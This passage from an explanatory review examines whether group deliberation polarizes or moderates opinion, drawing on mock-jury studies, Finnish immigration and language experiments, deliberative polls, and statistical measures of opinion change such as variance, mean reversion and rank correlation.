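*Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) used a much larger sample of more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 jury-eligible members. Jurors first judged punitive damages, which are awards meant to punish a defendant, individually and then deliberated as a jury. The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the amount their median member had wanted before deliberation. The researchers attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that in an argument about money, the case for a higher award is more persuasive than the case for a lower one.

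Averaging is also a simpler explanation for at least part of the increase. In one of Sunstein's examples, the awards that jurors initially favor have a median of $1 million but an average of $1.5 million, because a few jurors want to award a great deal. If the jurors settled on the average, their award would exceed the median by half without anyone having made a persuasive argument. But averaging can't explain the whole increase if Sunstein is right that a jury may well match or exceed the highest amount any member first proposed.

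The dollar awards are also an imperfect example of hardening, because a dollar scale has no midpoint or upper limit, and so no nearer end to move toward. The jurors' ratings of how severely to punish the defendant fit the law better, since deliberation raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones. Deliberation also made the dollar awards more erratic, so two juries hearing the same case could differ by more than two individual jurors would. This may be the more worrying result for anyone hoping that discussion will produce stable judgements.

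But a jury, unlike a deliberative poll, has to agree on a single verdict. Turner also mentions that Exxon funded the research and had a clear interest in learning what makes jurors raise or lower damages. The funding is a reason to want independent replication, but it isn't evidence of an error.

### The missing safeguards

Defenders of deliberative polling reply that the Colorado groups lacked the features that are supposed to make deliberation work. The groups had no balanced briefing materials or trained moderators, and the researchers deliberately kept liberals and conservatives apart. Fishkin's polls provide both the materials and the moderators, and they put people with different political views in the same groups.

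Sunstein largely accepts this. In a footnote to the 1999 paper, he acknowledges that Fishkin's groups "do not polarize, at least not systematically", and attributes this to the setting, in which organisers supply materials on each issue. In the experiments behind the law, participants supplied all the arguments themselves. The Colorado researchers later wrote that outside administrators or independent sources of information might weaken the effect, but could also strengthen it.

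The two sides agree more than it seems, but the reply depends on someone deciding what counts as balance. Sunstein wants deliberating groups to include a suitable range of reasonable views, but admits that it is hard to say which range is suitable without taking some position on the issue. An advisory board has the same problem when it decides which arguments to include in a briefing document.

Mixed groups may not reliably prevent hardening either. The communication researcher Magdalena Wojcieszak reported in 2011 that people with extreme views hardened in mixed discussion. Defenders can't dismiss this finding as easily as the Colorado one, because a mixed group includes people who can argue the other side, which makes a shortage of opposing arguments an unlikely explanation. Directional reasoning seems more plausible, because people who spend a discussion thinking up rebuttals may leave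 it more convinced.

In America in One Room, by contrast, the participants with the most extreme answers moved toward the middle relative to the controls. But Wojcieszak's result shows that bringing opponents together doesn't always moderate the views of those who disagree most.

### Enclaves with rules: the Finnish experiment

One way to test the defenders' reply is to give like-minded groups everything a deliberative poll provides except participants who disagree. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, did this in Finland in spring 2012, when immigration was a heated issue.

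The researchers sent a survey to a random sample of 12,000 adults in the Turku region and scored the answers to 14 questions on a scale from 0 (most opposed to immigration) to 14 (most in favour). They invited only people with clearly restrictive or clearly permissive views and randomly assigned those who volunteered to like-minded groups (enclaves), mixed groups or a control group. The discussion groups had 207 members in total, split into five restrictive enclaves, ten permissive enclaves and eleven mixed groups with four people from each side. Another 369 people served as controls.

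All participants heard a short factual briefing and then spent about four hours in a group of roughly eight with a trained moderator, who read out rules about respecting other opinions, giving reasons and staying open to other points of view. The enclaves and the mixed groups followed the same procedure, so they differed mainly in who their members were.

The table shows average scores from Grönlund and colleagues. The last column subtracts the change among controls who started on the same side. Without deliberating, restrictive controls became 0.49 points more permissive, and permissive controls became 0.51 points more restrictive.

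| Participants | Before | After | Change | Change beyond controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive, in enclaves | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.18 |
| Restrictive, in mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +1.31 |
| Permissive, in enclaves | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
| Permissive, in mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | +0.45 |

Sunstein's law of group polarization predicts that people who oppose immigration will oppose it more after talking to each other. Grönlund and colleagues emphasise that participants in their restrictive enclaves, groups of people who opposed immigration, became more tolerant overall, and that four of the five enclaves moved in that direction. They conclude that deliberative norms curb polarization.

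However, people with restrictive views in the control group, who stayed at home, softened almost as much. This may be because the surveys had made them think about immigration, or because of regression to the mean. There is therefore little sign that talking among themselves made the restrictive enclaves more moderate. Still, the enclaves did not harden, which is evidence against a universal law that like-minded groups become more extreme when they deliberate.

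The permissive enclaves' results look worse for the defenders when compared with the control group. The enclaves' scores rose by only 0.29 points, a barely significant change, but similar people in the control group drifted toward the middle over the same period. Relative to those controls, the permissive enclaves moved 0.8 points toward their own end of the scale, despite the briefing, the moderators and the rules. This comparison is rough, because the groups didn't start from exactly the same scores. In further analysis, the hardening was concentrated among members who had learned little from the event, which fits Sunstein's suspicion that one-sided discussion does most damage where it leaves errors uncorrected.

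In the mixed groups, as in Dallas, nearly all the movement came from one side. People with restrictive views moved a long way toward the middle, while people with permissive views stayed where they were. Those who started with the most restrictive views moved furthest, by more than two points on average. Wojcieszak found the reverse, although regression to the mean could explain some of this movement, since it would also be strongest for them. Three weeks later, 24 of the 86 participants who had started on the restrictive side had crossed to the permissive side, including 11 from enclaves.

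Relative to the controls, all four sets of participants became more permissive, whichever side they started on and whoever they talked to. Neither the law of group polarization nor the theory that deliberation moderates opinion predicts that. Something about the topic of immigration or this event seems to have favoured the permissive side's arguments. People may have felt uncomfortable expressing hostility to immigrants, though their answers were anonymous and the restrictive enclaves continued to become more permissive after the event. The briefing left out politically controversial statistics, such as those on crime and unemployment, and some restrictive participants had an immigrant in their group, which was associated with a larger shift. Grönlund and colleagues also suggest that arguments based on prejudice are hard to sustain when people have to justify them.

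The experiment has two limits as a test of the reply. First, all its groups followed the rules, so it can't show what the enclaves would have done without them. In another Finnish study, *Samtal om svenskan*, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) examined the rules themselves in discussions about the Swedish language, and concluded that moderated discussion rules counteract polarization in like-minded groups. Second, the enclaves were a fairly mild version of the groups Sunstein fears. Their members were strangers who met once and didn't know they had been grouped by opinion, whereas Sunstein expects the largest shifts in groups with a strong shared identity and in groups that meet repeatedly without hearing from anyone else.

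The same experiment gives little basis for predicting whose opinions will harden. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) found no difference in social background, thinking or emotions between participants who became more extreme and those who became more moderate. They also object to treating hardening as suspicious and moderation as desirable, since either might be a reasonable response to what a person has heard.

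### How far the law reaches

The evidence for hardening is strongest for people who already agree, talk without a moderator, and have only each other's arguments to draw on. Many studies, across many topics, find hardening in such groups, and there are plausible reasons for it. Turner's criticism leaves a good deal of doubt about the size of the effect, and the betting experiment shows that not every like-minded group hardens. Party meetings, activist groups and online forums resemble these experiments more closely than deliberative polls do.

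Even there, hardening may have a benefit. Sunstein notes that mixed groups tend to give least weight to members with low social status, who in some times and places have included women, African Americans and people with less education. Meeting separately may be the only way they can work out their views and eventually be heard. Sunstein therefore wants to keep enclaves, but in contact with the outside world.

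Applying the law to deliberative polls is mostly extrapolation. Sunstein himself, in a passage that Grönlund and colleagues quote, expects a group with two equally matched, open-minded camps to move toward the middle. But random assignment doesn't guarantee equally matched camps. If 80 percent of the public favours a policy, a random group of 13 will contain, on average, about ten supporters and three opponents. Most of what the members know will favour the policy, and so will most of the social pressure. The organisers must then rely on the briefing materials, the experts and the moderator to make up for the shortage of opponents. Luskin and colleagues tested whether they succeed by analysing 21 deliberative polls.

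## The case that deliberation has no fixed tendency

In the 21 polls, small groups became more extreme slightly less than half the time. Luskin and colleagues conclude that deliberation has no built-in direction. They think it corrects whatever was wrong with people's opinions beforehand, so it should moderate opinion on some issues and harden it on others.

### Social pressure and weighing arguments

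Luskin and colleagues think one way discussion can change minds is through the social pressure that Sunstein describes, which should make a group's members more alike and more extreme. Some people, often the less advantaged, also speak less confidently or are listened to less, so the group may drift toward the opinions of its male, richer or better-educated members. Luskin and colleagues call this drift "domination". If social pressure caused most changes of opinion, the great majority of groups should become more uniform, more extreme and closer to the opinions of their advantaged members.

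The other way is to weigh the arguments. People who do this learn new facts, including some that count against their own position, and get a better idea of which policy suits their values. Their answers should move toward the attitudes they would hold after full consideration, which could be more moderate or more extreme depending on how they formed their original opinions.

Suppose a group's average support for a policy is 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 because its members mostly hear from supporters, but would be 0.7 with unlimited information and reflection. A good discussion might lower the average to 0.78, moderating opinion. On another issue, the same group starts at 0.55 because hardly anyone has thought about it, but full consideration would take the average to 0.8. A good discussion might raise it to 0.65, hardening opinion. In both cases, discussion moves the average closer to where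 full consideration would take it.

Luskin and colleagues thought that opinions were commonly distorted in two directions. One-sided news, like-minded neighbours and social inequality pushed them towards the extremes, while inattention and ignorance kept them near the middle. They saw no strong reason to think either set was much stronger, so they expected deliberation to harden opinion in about half of groups. If anything, they expected slightly more moderation than hardening, because politics has become more tribal.

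This theory can explain some results from Dallas that the simplest case for moderation can't. Republicans became less hostile to admitting refugees, perhaps because they had mostly heard one side. Support for baby bonds collapsed in both parties, perhaps because few people had thought about the cost. But the theory explains both results partly because it is so flexible that, without knowing people's full-consideration attitudes, anyone can describe a move in either direction as a correction.

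### What happened in the 21 polls

To measure hardening, Luskin and colleagues use this formula:

Hardening = (group average after − group average before) × S

S is 1 if the group started above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 scores +0.1, and so does one that goes from 0.4 to 0.3. A negative score means moderation. Oddly, a group that changes sides by going from 0.55 to 0.05 scores −0.5, which counts as strong moderation even though its members end up almost unanimously opposed.

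The polls ran from 1994 to 2009. Eleven were in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union, and one each in China, Australia and Bulgaria. Five were held online. Topics included crime, the British monarchy, electricity supply and foreign policy. Luskin and colleagues count 5,736 participants in 372 small groups, although their list of the polls adds up to 6,084 participants and 397 groups. They analyse each group's opinion on each issue separately, so the 1996 poll on the monarchy, with 15 groups and four issues, gives 60 "group-issue pairs". All the polls together give 2,601 pairs covering 139 issues.

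Groups hardened in 45.4 percent of the pairs. The average shift was 0.022 toward moderation, slightly less than if five people in a group of twenty had each lowered their support by 0.1. Members became more alike in 59.5 percent of pairs, but this effect was also weak. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out opinions are, fell by only 0.013 on average. Groups moved toward the opinions of their advantaged members in 44.7 to 48.5 percent of pairs, depending on whether the researchers defined advantage by gender, education, income or all three. Advantaged and disadvantaged members generally moved toward each other.

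The small averages are informative because participants did change their minds. The average participant's answer moved by 0.203, or about four fifths of a step on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some of that movement is noise, because people often give a slightly different answer when asked the same question twice. But random changes largely cancel out in an average, and average opinion on an issue still moved by 0.092 in one direction or the other, about four times the net shift toward moderation.

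### Why a near-zero average doesn't prove good reasoning

Luskin and colleagues use these results as a rough test of the quality of discussion. They argue that social pressure should produce a strong tendency to harden, so the absence of one suggests that participants were weighing the arguments. The premise about social pressure is reasonable, and the results are strong evidence that deliberative polls don't routinely drive groups to extremes. But it doesn't follow that participants were weighing the arguments.

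The averages could be close to zero even if biased briefing materials misled participants every time. If the materials favoured one side on every issue, and that side had nothing to do with which way the public leaned, groups would harden on about half the issues and moderate on the others. Opposite distortions could also cancel out within a single poll, for example if social pressure pushed groups toward extremes while regression to the mean, or politeness toward opponents, pulled them back. The scores are before-and-after differences with no control group, so they don't show how much answers would have changed without deliberation.

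It is also hard to see what result would have counted against the theory. Luskin and colleagues suggest that people could judge a deliberative design by how much hardening, uniformity and domination it produces, because a discussion that produces a lot of them "may not be much of a deliberation". But if strong hardening shows that a discussion wasn't deliberative, no experiment could show that deliberation hardens opinion.

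The sample of 2,601 pairs is also less impressive than it sounds, because all the groups in a poll read the same briefing and heard the same experts, so they were likely to move in the same direction. Luskin and colleagues allow for this by treating results on the same issue as related when they calculate the margin of error. They also acknowledge that they didn't choose the countries and issues at random. The overall averages don't separate lopsided groups from evenly divided ones, so they could hide hardening in groups with only two or three dissenters.

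Fishkin and Luskin have spent years developing the deliberative poll, so they have an interest in showing that it works. But they have made their data public, and the criticisms above concern how to interpret the data, not whether it is accurate.

### Eighty studies with different methods

*Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts et al., 2023) reviews 80 studies published between 1966 and 2022 and extends well beyond deliberative polls. Discussion affected polarization in 67 of the studies, increasing it in 29 and reducing it in 31. The effect had no clear direction in the other seven.

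This near tie comes from combining very different studies. Fifteen of the discussions lasted less than an hour and 17 lasted more than three days. In a few studies, participants watched other people deliberate or looked at YouTube videos instead of holding a discussion. Researchers also defined polarization differently, with some measuring whether a group moved toward one extreme and others measuring whether it split into opposing camps.

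The table uses figures from Caluwaerts and colleagues to show how often different kinds of study reported each result. The remaining studies in each row were inconclusive.

| Kind of study | More polarization | Less polarization | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 64% | 27% | 11 |
| Mixed groups | 26% | 55% | 42 |
| With a facilitator | 24% | 52% | 46 |
| Without a facilitator | 56% | 16% | 25 |
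| Face to face | 31% | 41% | 51 |
| Online | 43% | 36% | 14 |
| Political science journals | 35% | 59% | 39 |
| Social psychology journals | 58% | 16% | 19 |

Caluwaerts and colleagues conclude that discussion reduces polarization when it follows the principles of deliberative democracy, with mixed groups and a facilitator, and tends to increase it otherwise. The table's results fit this conclusion, but these rows partly repeat the same comparison, because political scientists who study deliberation tend to use facilitators and random samples of the public, while social psychologists more often study brief discussions in small, specially selected groups. The table can't show which of these differences matters. The online row is especially weak evidence, since six studies found more polarization and five found less.

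Political scientists generally hope that deliberation will overcome disagreement, whereas psychologists have been looking for group polarization since the 1960s. Caluwaerts and colleagues acknowledge that each discipline may find it easier to publish the results it expects. They also suggest an alternative explanation for the success of facilitators: participants may pick up on what the organisers want and behave accordingly.

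A count like this weights a small classroom exercise the same as a national event and ignores the size of the effects. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that deliberation always polarizes opinion or always moderates it. About a quarter of the studies with facilitators still found more polarization, so having a facilitator does not guarantee that a group will avoid it.

Discussion improved people's feelings about each other more often than it brought their opinions closer together. It reduced hostility between groups in 54 percent of the studies that measured this and increased it in 25 percent. For opinions on issues, 34 percent found less polarization and 42 percent found more. The Pennsylvania poll showed a similar contrast.

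### Persuasion without polarization

People at a table can change one another's minds without pushing one another to extremes. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, tried to measure the two effects separately. They studied town hall meetings about the United States budget that the organisation AmericaSpeaks held in 19 cities on June 26, 2010. Their data cover 2,793 people at 339 tables, typically with about ten people each. Every table had a trained moderator and balanced reading material, which AmericaSpeaks had prepared with help from liberal and conservative organisations.

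AmericaSpeaks recruited people through local groups instead of drawing a random sample, so the event wasn't a deliberative poll. But the organisers assigned seats at random, by shuffling cards with table numbers on them. By chance, some tables were mostly liberal, some mostly conservative and some evenly mixed. Esterling and colleagues could therefore estimate how people's tablemates affected their opinions without worrying that like-minded people had chosen to sit together.

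Before and after the discussion, participants gave their opinions on six ways to reduce the deficit, including taxing the rich, cutting defence, cutting the growth of Social Security and Medicare, and creating a federal sales tax. Esterling and colleagues divided each person's change of opinion into three parts: a general move to the left or right, a change of view on the particular proposal, and random error. They counted only the first two as persuasion, and only to the extent that those changes depended on who else was at the table.

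People at more conservative tables moved to the right and people at more liberal tables moved to the left. The effect was large, and about the same for liberals, moderates and conservatives. Esterling and colleagues argue that under a law of group polarization, conservatives would have responded more and more strongly as their table became more conservative, and liberals would have done the same at liberal tables. Instead, the strength of the response stayed steady, or perhaps fell slightly. They found the same pattern at a 2007 meeting on health care in California, which the same organisation ran with some randomly recruited participants.

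This test rules out less than it seems to, because Sunstein's law of group polarization doesn't require the effect to accelerate. A conservative discussion group could move to the right in proportion to how conservative it already was and still pass the test, although Luskin and colleagues would call that polarization.

People at the same table also shifted together on individual proposals, in ways their general move to the left or right didn't explain. Participants who found the discussion informative were more likely to move against their own side's usual position, with liberals becoming more favourable to spending cuts and conservatives to taxing the rich. Esterling and colleagues take this as a sign that people were responding to reasons. That may be right, but the event was about how to reduce the deficit, so people who accepted that goal may have both found the day more informative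 and been readier to accept measures they disliked.

Participants completed the final survey privately, which makes it less likely that they were just trying to please others at their table. But views in Colorado's like-minded groups hardened on private surveys too, so privacy doesn't show that people had good reasons for changing their minds. There was weak evidence that liberals and moderates moved left at more diverse tables while conservatives stayed where they were, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

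A participant's final opinion depended partly on which card they drew, which is a mild problem for anyone who wants stable judgements from deliberation. Most of that chance variation averages out across 339 tables, but it wouldn't in a citizens' jury with a single group.

### Who hardened in Finland

Lindell and colleagues looked at individuals instead of group averages in the Finnish immigration experiment. They found that participants whose views hardened had learned from the discussion, as had those whose views moderated. Empathy was fairly high among both, and group pressure had little effect. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that listening moderates views and conformity hardens them.

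*Internal dynamics at work* (Lindell, 2023) also mentions the possibility, defended by the political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson, that someone who becomes more extreme may have worked out what they really want. The same could be true of someone who moderates, or who keeps their opinion and understands it better. Luskin and colleagues' theory allows for all of these outcomes, but knowing that people learned something doesn't show that their new opinions suit them better, because they could have learned mostly convenient facts.

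The makeup of the groups did seem to matter, as opinions were more likely to harden against immigration in groups with few or no immigrants. Lindell takes this as support for the view that marginalised people need to be present when others discuss them. A random sample won't reliably achieve this in groups of eight or twelve people, because a minority that makes up 5 percent of the population will be missing from many of them. Organisers could recruit extra members of the minority, but then the sample would no longer mirror the public unless researchers gave minority members' answers less weight.

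### Which parts of the design matter

If the outcome depends on the setting, organisers need to know which features affect it. Luskin and colleagues emphasise that organisers of deliberative polls don't ask for a joint decision, discourage participants from announcing which policy they support, and put a random mix of people in each group. Moderators and balanced information may also matter. Researchers have tested some of these features much better than others.

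The best experimental evidence concerns discussion rules. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, divided Finns into two camps by their attitudes toward a linguistic minority, then randomly assigned people within each camp to discuss the subject either freely or under deliberative norms. Only the groups that talked freely polarized. Since all the groups were like-minded, the difference can't come from mixing people with different views.

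Lindell and colleagues describe an experiment in which 187 Finnish speakers discussed the status of the Swedish language in 2014, when a citizens' initiative to end compulsory Swedish lessons had made it a heated issue. In half of the groups, a moderator enforced the same kind of rules as in the immigration experiment, and could also encourage people to criticise their own arguments and consider what absent opponents might say. The other half had neither rules nor a moderator. The researchers didn't test the rules separately, so it is unclear whether a sheet of rules would have been enough without the moderator.

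Researchers have also randomly varied the mix of people in discussion groups. In the Finnish immigration experiment, mixing mainly affected people with restrictive views. In the budget meetings, the balance of opinion at a table affected its members' final views.

One worry about mixed groups is that people may refuse to reason with their political opponents. *Does Party Identification Matter for Deliberation?* (van der Does and Mazepus, 2024) reports an online experiment that asked 626 people in Poland to imagine talking about refugees with someone who disagreed with them. Their stated willingness to give reasons and be respectful did not differ significantly according to whether this person supported their favourite or least favourite party. But participants never had to respond to a real opponent.

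The evidence on public voting and pressure for consensus is less direct. A group that has to agree will become more uniform, and Luskin and colleagues think the pressure to agree can also stop people from weighing the arguments properly. A show of hands halfway through might have a similar effect, because everyone can see which side is winning and it becomes embarrassing to switch. Psychologists' experiments on conformity and on repeating one's opinion support these ideas. But Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence yet on the effects of particular design features, and they suggest experiments comparing events with and without a search for consensus.

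The effect of information is hard to assess for a different reason. Experiments that separated information from discussion suggest that a briefing isn't enough on its own, but they don't show whether a balanced one prevents hardening once people start to talk. Testing that would require giving the briefing to some groups and not others, while keeping the moderators and the mix of people the same. Caluwaerts and colleagues can't settle this either, because they don't compare studies with and without information, and only seven of their 80 studies clearly provided none.

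## How opinion change is measured and why the measures disagree

Researchers analysing the same answers from a deliberative poll can disagree about whether opinion moderated because they use different measures. Some measures describe the whole sample or the parties: the average answer, the gap between parties, movement toward the nearer end of the scale, and the spread of answers. Others, such as mean reversion and rank correlation, follow individuals from the first survey to the second. Each measure leaves something out, and all of them can change even if nobody deliberates.

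### Averages, gaps and spread

The simplest measure is the change in the average answer:

Change in the mean = average after − average before

The change in the average shows which way the sample moved overall, but opposite moves cancel out. Luskin and colleagues give an example on a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), with steps of 0.25. A fifth of the sample moves from neutral to "agree", another fifth moves from neutral to "strongly agree", and 24 percent move from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". The average rises by 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.09. The average move, ignoring direction, is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.21, more than twice as large.

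The party gap doesn't show which party is on which side. If the parties swapped positions, with one going from 3 to 7 and the other from 7 to 3, the gap would still be 4. The gap also leaves out everyone who belongs to neither party. Fishkin and colleagues report feelings toward opponents by party for only about 300 of the 523 people who finished America in One Room. Their policy results were similar when they added independents who lean toward a party.

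Luskin and colleagues' hardening score multiplies the change in a group's average by S, which is 1 if the group starts above the midpoint (5 on a scale from 0 to 10) and −1 if it starts below. The score is therefore positive when the group moves toward the end of the scale nearer its starting point. It is undefined for a group that starts at exactly 5, and for a group that starts very close to 5, a slightly different starting average can reverse its sign. Groups also have more room to moderate than to harden, because they can move at most 5 points toward the nearer end but almost 10 points away from it. Luskin and colleagues reply that this doesn't bias their results, because modest moves are equally easy in both directions and moves across more than half the scale almost never happen.

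Variance measures how spread out the answers are:

Variance = sum of (each answer − average)² ÷ (number of people − 1)

When variance falls, people's answers have become more alike, but they could have converged anywhere on the scale. The variance is zero whether ten people all answer 10 or all answer 5.

If two parties are the same size, the overall variance in opinion is roughly the average variance within the parties plus the square of half the gap between their average opinions. The parties can therefore move closer together while the overall variance rises, if members of each party disagree more with one another.

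### Baby bonds by each measure

The baby bonds proposal shows how much the choice of measure matters. The party averages come from Fishkin and colleagues, and the whole-sample average from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. The other rows are calculated from the party averages.

| Measure | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' average | 6.82 | 3.51 | Fell by 3.31 |
| Republicans' average | 2.68 | 1.35 | Fell by 1.33 |
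| Party gap | 4.14 | 2.16 | Narrowed by 1.98 |
| Average with parties weighted equally | 4.75 | 2.43 | Hardened by 2.32 |
| Average of the whole sample | 5.08 | 2.46 | Moderated by 2.62 |

The party gap shows depolarization, but the average with the parties weighted equally shows hardening. That average started at 4.75, just below the midpoint, so S is −1. It then fell to 2.43, which gives a score of (2.43 − 4.75) × −1 = +2.32.

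But the average of the whole sample, which includes independents, starts just above the midpoint. S is now 1 and the score is (2.46 − 5.08) × 1 = −2.62, which counts as moderation even though the average went from almost exactly neutral to 2.5 points below neutral and support fell from 43 to 13 percent. S changes because the two starting averages, which differ by only a third of a point, fall on opposite sides of 5.

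Luskin and colleagues would score each small group separately, so groups that started at 4.9 and 5.1 and both ended at 2.5 would get opposite labels. Over thousands of cases, errors like this may largely cancel out. For a single proposal near the midpoint, it is safer to report the two averages without a label.

The variance due to the party gap fell from (4.14 ÷ 2)² = 4.28 to (2.16 ÷ 2)² = 1.17, again treating the parties as equal in size. The averages can't show whether Democrats came to agree more with other Democrats, so the overall variance could have fallen by more or less than this.

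The narrower gap and the move toward outright opposition are both real. The gap is the better measure of the risk of partisan deadlock, and the move toward the end of the scale is more relevant to whether discussion drives groups to extremes.

### What a control group removes

To isolate the effect of deliberation, researchers subtract the change in the control group, a calculation called difference-in-differences:

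Effect = (deliberators after − deliberators before) − (controls after − controls before)

In Dallas, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose 13.07 degrees, from 19.49 to 32.56. Among Democrats in the control group, it fell 0.69 degrees, from 21.75 to 21.06. The estimated effect is therefore 13.07 − (−0.69) = 13.76 degrees. According to the executive summary of America in One Room, deliberators' scores on factual questions rose by 14 percentage points and the controls' by 1, so the estimated effect on knowledge is 13 points.

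The same subtraction is possible and necessary for every measure in this section, because merely having answered the questions before can change even the spread of opinion. This effect is called panel conditioning.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, found signs of this in two large online deliberative polls held with Meta, one in 2022 on safety in virtual worlds and one in 2023 on generative AI. People in the control groups received no briefing and did not discuss the issues, yet the variance of their answers fell on 97 percent of the questions in 2022 and 98 percent in 2023, typically by 6 or 7 percent. Without a control group, researchers could easily have attributed similar convergence among the participants to deliberation.

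Subtracting the controls' change measures the event's effect only if the deliberators would have changed as much as the controls had they not attended. For the Dallas event, NORC randomly assigned voters to the deliberation and control groups, but of the 2,741 people in the deliberation group who completed the first survey, only 526 took part. If people willing to spend a weekend discussing politics were already more likely to change their minds that month, the subtraction would count some of that change as an effect of the event.

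This is unlikely to explain the largest shifts in Dallas, since opinion in the control group hardly moved. It is a bigger problem for changes of about half a point.

### Why extreme answers become milder

Suppose 300 people all have an underlying view of 8 out of 10, but each is equally likely to answer 6, 8 or 10 on any given day. About 100 of them answer 10 on the first survey. On the second survey, those 100 people split roughly evenly between 6, 8 and 10, so their average falls from 10 to 8 although nobody's view has changed. The average for the people who first answered 6 rises to 8 for the same reason, and the average of all 300 stays at 8.

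Regression to the mean affects any analysis that selects people for their extreme answers, as Fishkin and colleagues did when they followed partisans who had started at 0 or 10. On baby bonds, Democrats who had started at 10 ended at an average of 4.56, and Republicans who had started at 0 ended at 0.39. The gap fell from 10 to 4.17, but it could not have grown, because it started as wide as the scale.

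Fishkin and colleagues therefore compared these people with controls who had also started at 0 or 10. If the controls' answers move two points toward the middle and the deliberators' move five, chance can account for two of the five points and deliberation for the other three. After this comparison, convergence was still significant on all 26 proposals, which answers the objection well as long as extreme answers were about equally erratic in both groups.

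Another check is to count everyone who gives an extreme answer on each survey, without tracking individuals. In the example, about 100 people answer 10 on each survey, so random variation doesn't reduce the count. In Dallas, the share of Republicans who answered 10 on repealing the Affordable Care Act fell by more than half, which regression to the mean alone would not produce.

Goyal and colleagues measure the same tendency across the whole scale:

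Mean reversion = −(correlation between first answer and change in answer)

A positive value means that people who started above the average tended to come down and those who started below it tended to go up. Some reversion is inevitable. If both answers were random, mean reversion would be 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71.

If the first and second answers are unrelated and each set has variance V, the change (the second answer minus the first) has variance 2V. The covariance between the first answer and the change is −V, because the first answer is subtracted to get the change. Dividing −V by the square root of V × 2V gives a correlation of −1 ÷ √2.

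If the variance stays the same and the correlation between people's first and second answers is r, mean reversion is √((1 − r) ÷ 2). Anything that weakens this correlation raises mean reversion, whether people changed their minds or ticked a box carelessly.

Goyal and colleagues call mean reversion "stance softening", but the term can be misleading because mean reversion is movement toward the group's average, not toward the middle of the scale. If the group's average is 9, someone who moves from 5 to 8 is reverting to the mean, although we would normally say that their view had hardened.

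### Opinion mixing in the Meta forums

Goyal and colleagues are mainly interested in whether people change places in the order from least to most supportive. If the answers become less spread out, everyone might have moved part of the way toward the average, leaving the most supportive person still the most supportive. Or some sceptics might have become supporters while some supporters developed doubts. The average and the variance could be the same in both cases.

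To tell them apart, Goyal and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (the Greek letter tau). It compares every possible pair of people and asks whether the one who gave the higher answer on the first survey also did so on the second:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

If every pair keeps its order, τ is 1, and if every pair reverses, τ is −1. A lower τ means more opinion mixing.

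Suppose Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev answer 2, 4, 6 and 8. If every answer rises by one point, the average changes but τ is 1. If they instead answer 6, 4, 2 and 8, the average and variance stay the same, but three of the six pairs reverse (Ann and Ben, Ann and Carla, and Ben and Carla). The other three keep their order, so τ is (3 − 3) ÷ 6 = 0.

Rank correlation doesn't show which way opinion moved or how far. Two people who swap scores of 5 and 6 affect it as much as two who swap scores of 0 and 10. It also needs a control group, because people who answer a little erratically will change rank without reconsidering anything.

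The table gives the results for the two forums. The 2022 survey had 71 opinion questions and the 2023 survey had 44.

| | 2022 deliberators | 2022 controls | 2023 deliberators | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median rank correlation | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |
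| Median mean reversion | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

Rank correlation (τ) was lower among the deliberators than among the controls on 97 percent of the questions in 2022 and 93 percent in 2023, but the difference was small. The share of pairs that reverse order is (1 − τ) ÷ 2, so about 35 in every 100 pairs reversed among the 2022 controls and about 38 among the deliberators. In 2023, the figures were about 31 and 34, which means that in both years most of the reshuffling happened without any deliberation.

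Some of these reversals also come from the way Goyal and colleagues handle ties. They rank people who give the same answer in a random order, and use that same order for both surveys. Two people who tie in both surveys therefore never count as reversing, but two who tie in only one count as reversing about half the time.

The effect on variance was less consistent. In 2022, deliberators' answers became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions, while the controls' answers did so on only two, by less than 1 percent. Relative to the change among controls, deliberation typically increased disagreement in 2022 and slightly reduced it in 2023. Both forums used the same online platform, so changing the topic and the participants may be enough to reverse the effect.

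Mean reversion was only a little higher among the deliberators than among the controls. The median difference across questions was 0.019 in 2022 and 0.048 in 2023. (These figures don't exactly match the differences between the medians in the table.) Deliberation may have softened opinions slightly, but without controls, researchers would have measured mean reversion of nearly 0.6 and might have attributed all of it to deliberation.

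### Reconsideration or noisier answers

Goyal and colleagues take the lower rank correlation as a sign that people reconsidered their positions. But people's ranks could also have changed because they answered the final survey less carefully. They had taken part in up to four online discussions, and some may have been tired of the subject by then. Careless answers would lower rank correlation and raise mean reversion, and both forums showed this pattern.

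Carelessness should usually also increase the variance of answers. This fits many of the 2022 results, but in 2023 the deliberators' variance fell on 40 of the 44 questions, typically by more than the controls' did. The changes in variance also differed much more between questions among the deliberators than among the controls. General inattention should affect most questions similarly, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

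Some people may have had no real opinion to reconsider. If someone knows nothing about virtual worlds, their first answer may be close to a guess. A weekend of discussion could give them a definite view unrelated to that guess, which would lower rank correlation. This would be a success for deliberative polling, but the person would have formed an opinion rather than revised one.

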